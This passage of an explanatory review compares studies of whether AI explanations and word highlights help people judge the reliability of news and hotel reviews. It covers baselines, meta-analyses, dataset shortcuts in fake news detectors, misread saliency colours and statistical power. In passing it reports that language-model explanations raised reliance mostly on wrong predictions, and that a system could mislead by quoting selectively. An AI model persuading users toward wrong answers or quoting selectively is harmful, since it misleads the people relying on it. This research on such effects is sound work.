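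Warren and Shklovski found no such harm. They suggest that their explanations, which quoted specific parts of the evidence, may have made flaws easier to spot than the general summaries used in earlier studies. That fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer easy to check. However, the studies also used different models, claims and questions. Warren and Shklovski's participants could also open the documents alongside the explanation, and having the documents may have protected them.

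Showing evidence also creates problems. Warren and Shklovski removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Many participants complained about this, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format, language or use of statistics. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified the sources. Warren and Shklovski warn that a system could also mislead people by quoting selectively. Readers who checked such quotations against the documents on screen would find them accurate, but couldn't tell which documents the system had left out.

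## Why do the studies disagree?

Most of the direct evidence on highlights and reliability comes from five experiments, and their results disagree. The table shows how the experiments differed. Years are those of final publication, and the last column compares highlights with the verdict alone where the researchers made that comparison.

| Experiment | Other groups | Right verdicts | Highlights | Result |
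|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews (2019) | Unaided; verdict only | About 87% | Unsigned words from a real linear classifier | Accuracy up 10.6 points |
| Horne and colleagues, news articles (2019) | Unaided; verdict only | 100% | Phrases illustrating named features from real random forests | Ratings of unreliable articles better by 0.95 on a 10-point scale; no clear change for other articles |
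| Mohseni and colleagues, headlines (2021) | Unaided; verdict only | 75% | Unsigned words from a real detector's attention weights | Agreement rate down from about 0.70 to 0.51; effect on accuracy not reported |
| Lim and Perrault, headlines (2023) | Verdict only | Apparently 100% | Mock-up word displays, two signed and one unsigned | Score up 0.25 on a 4-point scale with one signed style; no significant change with the other two |
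| Schmitt and colleagues, news items (2024) | Verdict only | 75% | Passages marked by hand | No reported test against the verdict alone; crowdworkers gained 9 points across all versions |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Lai and Tan counted correct answers, Horne and colleagues averaged ratings, and the clearest result from Mohseni and colleagues is about how often people consulted and followed the detector. A finding of lower agreement with the detector doesn't contradict a finding of higher accuracy. It remains unclear why highlights beside a verdict produced a large gain on hotel reviews, a moderate one on unreliable articles, and little or nothing elsewhere. Differences in participants can't explain much of this, because all five teams recruited mainly crowdworkers.

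### The choice of baseline

The same display looks far more useful when compared with no help than when compared with a verdict alone. Lai and Tan's heatmap group was 21.4 points more accurate than unaided readers, but only 10.6 points more accurate than readers who saw only the verdict. In Horne and colleagues' experiment, the explained verdict improved ratings of reliable articles by 0.46 points over the text alone, but made them 0.24 points worse than the verdict alone did. Both teams made these comparisons within one experiment, so the differences don't depend on comparing separate studies.

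Newer work shows the same split. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy at these stages was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8%. A researcher who compared only the first and last stages could report that explained AI raised accuracy by 11.8 points, even though accuracy fell by one point when the explanation was added. Judging from the published statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so that fall could be due to chance.

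Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, support the same conclusion. To compare results measured on different scales, analysts divide each difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Accuracy in these experiments typically had a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 is a difference of roughly one percentage point.

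*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found nine articles with suitable data. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found 27. The table gives their average effects, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Meta-analysis | Explained AI against no help | Explained AI against verdict alone |
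|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Haag's estimates suggest that, on average, most of the benefit comes from the verdict, and the explanation adds about one percentage point. The comparison with no help draws on 4,589 participants, and the comparison with the verdict draws on 7,706. For feature attribution alone, the estimate is 0.11, which is not significantly different from the estimates for other kinds of explanation.

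Schemmer and colleagues also report that explained AI helps more with text than with tables of data, with an effect of 0.72 for text. This effect is measured against no AI help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of highlights. The two largest text effects, 1.44 and 1.65, come from the hotel review experiment by Lai and colleagues, in which everyone who saw the AI's verdict also saw signed highlights. Only three of the 11 comparisons with a bare verdict involved text. They all come from Carton and colleagues' study of toxic comments, and all three effects are within 0.1 of zero.

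These averages also cover tasks unlike judging news, such as predicting incomes or choosing insulin doses. Schemmer and colleagues even counted a confidence score as an explanation. Haag included only experiments whose answers could be classed as right or wrong, and cited none of the four news experiments in the table above. The meta-analyses are therefore a reasonable guide to explanations in general, but not enough to settle how highlights affect news readers.

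The choice of baseline explains why one researcher can call a result a success and another can call a similar result a failure. It doesn't explain the large gain on hotel reviews, which remains when the verdict is the baseline. With 20 reviews per person, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, so Lai and Tan's gain is at most about one standard deviation, which is still about ten times Haag's average.

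### How much better the model is than its readers

Persuading readers to agree with a model helps only when the model is more accurate than they are. Lai and Tan's model was 25 points more accurate than people who saw its verdict. Mohseni and colleagues' detector was right 75% of the time. Among participants who saw only its verdict, the share of chosen stories that were true was between 68.4% and 75.05%, at most 6.6 points below the detector's accuracy.

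If persuasion alone produced Lai and Tan's gain, the heatmap won readers over in 42% of their disagreements with the model. Equally strong persuasion in the headline experiment, if the same rule roughly applied to choosing stories, would have produced a gain of at most:

0.42 × 6.6 = 2.8 points

Mohseni and colleagues' heatmap lowered agreement, so it may not have persuaded anyone. But the experiment was so small that even a persuasive heatmap could have looked ineffective.

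*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the role of relative skill across 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. People using AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was stronger, but better than people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger.

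One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe kept the interface, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy the same, and changed the task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. On hotel reviews, people gained 14 points from the AI but would have done better by always following it. This experiment shows that equally accurate AIs can help in different ways on different tasks, but it didn't test word highlights.

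None of the five main experiments varied how often the verdicts were actually right. Lai and Tan changed only the accuracy they claimed for their model. The evidence on this cause comes mostly from comparing different studies, or right and wrong verdicts within one study. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on its predictions more, largely where the predictions were wrong, but accuracy didn't change meaningfully. Testing only correct predictions would have hidden that problem.

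A model's accuracy can't fully explain the disagreement, however. Horne and colleagues and Lim and Perrault apparently both used only correct verdicts, so any extra persuasion should have improved readers' judgments. But the explanation did not improve ratings of reliable articles in the first study, and two of the three word displays gave headline readers no significant benefit in the second.

The two broadest meta-analyses differ on whether explanations matter. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between experiments with explanations and those without. In a sequel about generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI outperformed people alone (by an effect size of 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). In the sequel, however, experiments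 with explanations showed larger gains over people alone than experiments without them (p = 0.002).

That finding is weak evidence in favor of explanations. Experiments with and without them may differ in their tasks, participants and models, and the baseline is people who had no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and didn't correct for the number of factors they examined. They also excluded simple classifiers and simulated systems, the kinds of system used in all five main experiments.

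### Signs, names and mock-ups

In the table, signed highlights and named features each produced a gain, but the largest gain came from Lai and Tan's heatmap, which had neither. Lim and Perrault's LIME style had signs but was not significantly better than the verdict alone. When readers can already see the verdict, signs evidently aren't necessary for a gain and don't guarantee one.

Two teams compared signed and unsigned highlights directly. In Lim and Perrault's experiment, the SHAP and attention styles also differed in layout. The hotel review experiment by Lai and colleagues is a cleaner test. Signed highlights had a ten-point advantage there, but probably because they revealed the model's verdict, so the advantage should mostly disappear when the verdict is already on the screen.

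The effect of naming features is less certain, because none of the five experiments showed people the same phrases both with and without the names. Readers in Horne and colleagues' study may have benefited from learning that a phrase was "subjective", from the highlight itself, or from the list of features beside the article.

Whether the highlights came from a real model doesn't explain the disagreement either, because highlights from real models produced the largest gain, a moderate gain and the fall in agreement. The closest direct test is Lai and Tan's comparison of a real heatmap with a random one. Guo and colleagues' analysis puts the real heatmap's advantage at only three points, and that estimate is uncertain. Choosing the right words seems to have mattered less than showing some highlights beside the verdict.

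Mock-ups could still make highlights look better than they are, because a designer can choose words that seem sensible, while a real detector may mark words that mean nothing to a reader. Schmitt and colleagues used hand-marked passages, perhaps the most favourable case, but they reported no test against the verdict alone, so we cannot tell whether this helped.

### Do the marked words say anything about truth?

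The gains were largest where the wording offered good evidence. Invented hotel reviews use different words from real ones, and Horne and colleagues' raters partly defined an unreliable article by its tone. The wording of a headline about an event gives a reader much less evidence. The results in the table fit this pattern, but hotel reviews also had a wide gap between the model's accuracy and the readers'. No team in the table tested the same display on both kinds of text, so the two causes can't be separated.

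A classifier may judge news accurately from clues that have nothing to do with truth. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a collection that researchers often use to train fake news detectors. The collection combines 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Any habit that distinguishes Reuters from those outlets therefore helps a classifier separate "real" from "fake".

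The easiest clue to whether an article is real or fake is its subject label, which is outside the text. Real and fake articles never share a label, so a classifier that saw only the label made no mistakes. The agency's name was another clue, appearing in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. About 19% of the articles in an ordinary test set were also exact copies of training articles.

Verma removed all three problems, but a simple linear classifier still achieved an F1 score of 0.98 by learning house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays counted towards "real", while "video", "getty" and "featured image" counted towards "fake". Deleting the 1,000 most influential words reduced the score only to 0.93, because the style differed throughout the text. Using headlines alone also gave a score of 0.93.

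The classifiers' accuracy did not carry over when Verma tested them on a different collection, 1,267 short political statements that PolitiFact had checked. Given one false statement and one true one, a classifier rated the false one as more likely to be fake only 54% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. None was more accurate than calling every statement true. The statements averaged 18 words and the articles 415, which may explain part of the failure.

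A more powerful model didn't solve the problem. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, scored 0.999 on the original collection. But when Verma trained the classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others, DistilBERT's ability to rank fake articles above real ones fell more than the best linear classifier's. It had learned the differences in style more thoroughly, and those differences were a poor guide to new subjects.

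Suppose we give a classifier like this an invented sentence: "A health official said on Tuesday that flu vaccines contain tracking chips." A faithful signed display could colour "said" and "Tuesday" as evidence that the story is real. In a true story, it could colour a closing "Watch the video" and a Getty photo credit as evidence that the story is fake. The highlights would describe the classifier correctly but would not help the reader judge whether either story was true.

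An alert reader could still tell from such highlights that the classifier doesn't check facts. But the highlights don't show which verdicts are wrong, and they leave out most of the evidence. The average training article contained about 190 of the words and word pairs that Verma's linear classifiers used, so a display of ten would omit about 95% of them. A reader might dismiss "Tuesday" as irrelevant without knowing whether the verdict depended on it.

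None of the five main experiments used this collection, but the link between highlights and truth varied among them too. The words highlighted in Lai and Tan's study were useful clues to deception, at least for Chicago hotels, while Mohseni and colleagues' detector may have learned to treat the language of debunking as a sign of fake news. Highlights that helped readers in one experiment are therefore only weak evidence that highlights would help in another.

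### Do readers understand the colours?

A faithful highlight can still mislead readers if they misjudge how much the marked word mattered. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 50 crowdworkers. Each person saw 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

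Schuff and colleagues chose the strength of each colour at random. If people read the colours accurately, their ratings should have depended on the shading and not on the words underneath. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to nearly 7,500 ratings to estimate the separate effect of each property, allowing for differences between people and sentences.

Colour had by far the strongest effect, so participants had broadly understood the display. But several other properties also changed the ratings:

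- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it stand out.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important, even with the same shading.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than neutral ones.
- Ratings rose as people worked through the 150 sentences.

People also judged a word's colour against the other colours in its sentence, so the same shade could seem important in one text and minor in another. Some participants relied on their own idea of what should matter. One rated a full stop only 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color".

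A second study used a task closer to judging news. Schuff and colleagues told 25 German speakers that the highlights came from a fact-checking AI. Word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences again affected the ratings. Capitalised words, numbers and expressions of time such as "today" also seemed more important to participants. They may have given these words extra weight because they seem relevant to fact-checking.

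In a third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the random colours with scores from a real sentiment classifier, and word length still affected people's ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of the effects on sentences from Wikipedia, with both random scores and SHAP values.

These biases could make readers miss a classifier's most useful clues. In the hotel reviews, short words such as "I" and "my" were important signs of deception, but readers may underrate them beside a long, vivid adjective. In Verma's collection, a highlight on "said" would be a good reason to doubt the classifier, but a reader who assumes that "said" can't have mattered would discount the highlight.

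Changing the display can reduce misreading. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, word length no longer affected readers' ratings of how important each word seemed. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors reduced the drift over time. However, they did not ask readers whether a text was reliable. Misreading could explain why Lim and Perrault's readers did worse on true headlines when dark shading marked influential words, but no experiment in the table tested that directly.

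### Small groups and many comparisons

Some of the disagreement may be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly this many people per group:

n = 15.7 / d²

d is the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations. If Haag's average d of 0.09 is right, the formula gives about 1,900 people per group, far more than any of the five main experiments had.

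| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Horne and colleagues | about 218 | 0.27 |
| Schmitt and colleagues, crowdworkers | about 135 | 0.34 |
| Lai and Tan | 80 | 0.44 |
| Mohseni and colleagues | about 37 | 0.65 |
| Lim and Perrault | 30 | 0.72 |

These limits are approximate, because they count each reader once and ignore differences in how many texts each person judged. But they show that a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that highlights had no effect. The gain Lai and Tan found was large enough to detect easily with 80 people per group. An average-sized gain would probably have been missed in every row.

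Small groups also inflate the gains that reach significance. With 30 people per group, a simple comparison is significant only if the observed difference exceeds about half a standard deviation, more than five times Haag's average. Lim and Perrault's SHAP style had an advantage of about 0.49 standard deviations, right at that limit. They compared five kinds of report with the verdict alone, which made it more likely that at least one would look better by chance. Horne and colleagues' 28 tests for differences between kinds of reader carry the same risk.

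Poor reporting makes it harder to tell a real effect from chance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, the visual counterpart of word heatmaps. Only 52.9% reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed, and only 13.2% measured how often people agreed with the AI. Without measuring agreement, researchers can't easily tell whether an explanation improved people's judgement or just made them follow the AI.

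Haag's results suggest that chance explains much of the variation in the wider literature. Across 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained verdicts, chance could not account for about half the variation in results. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, that share fell to 15%, and the variation was no longer significantly greater than chance would produce (p = 0.15). Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, but such a large drop means a few comparisons account for most of the apparent conflict.

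Experiments with a higher risk of bias also showed larger benefits. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias by checking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The average benefit of adding an explanation to a verdict was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).
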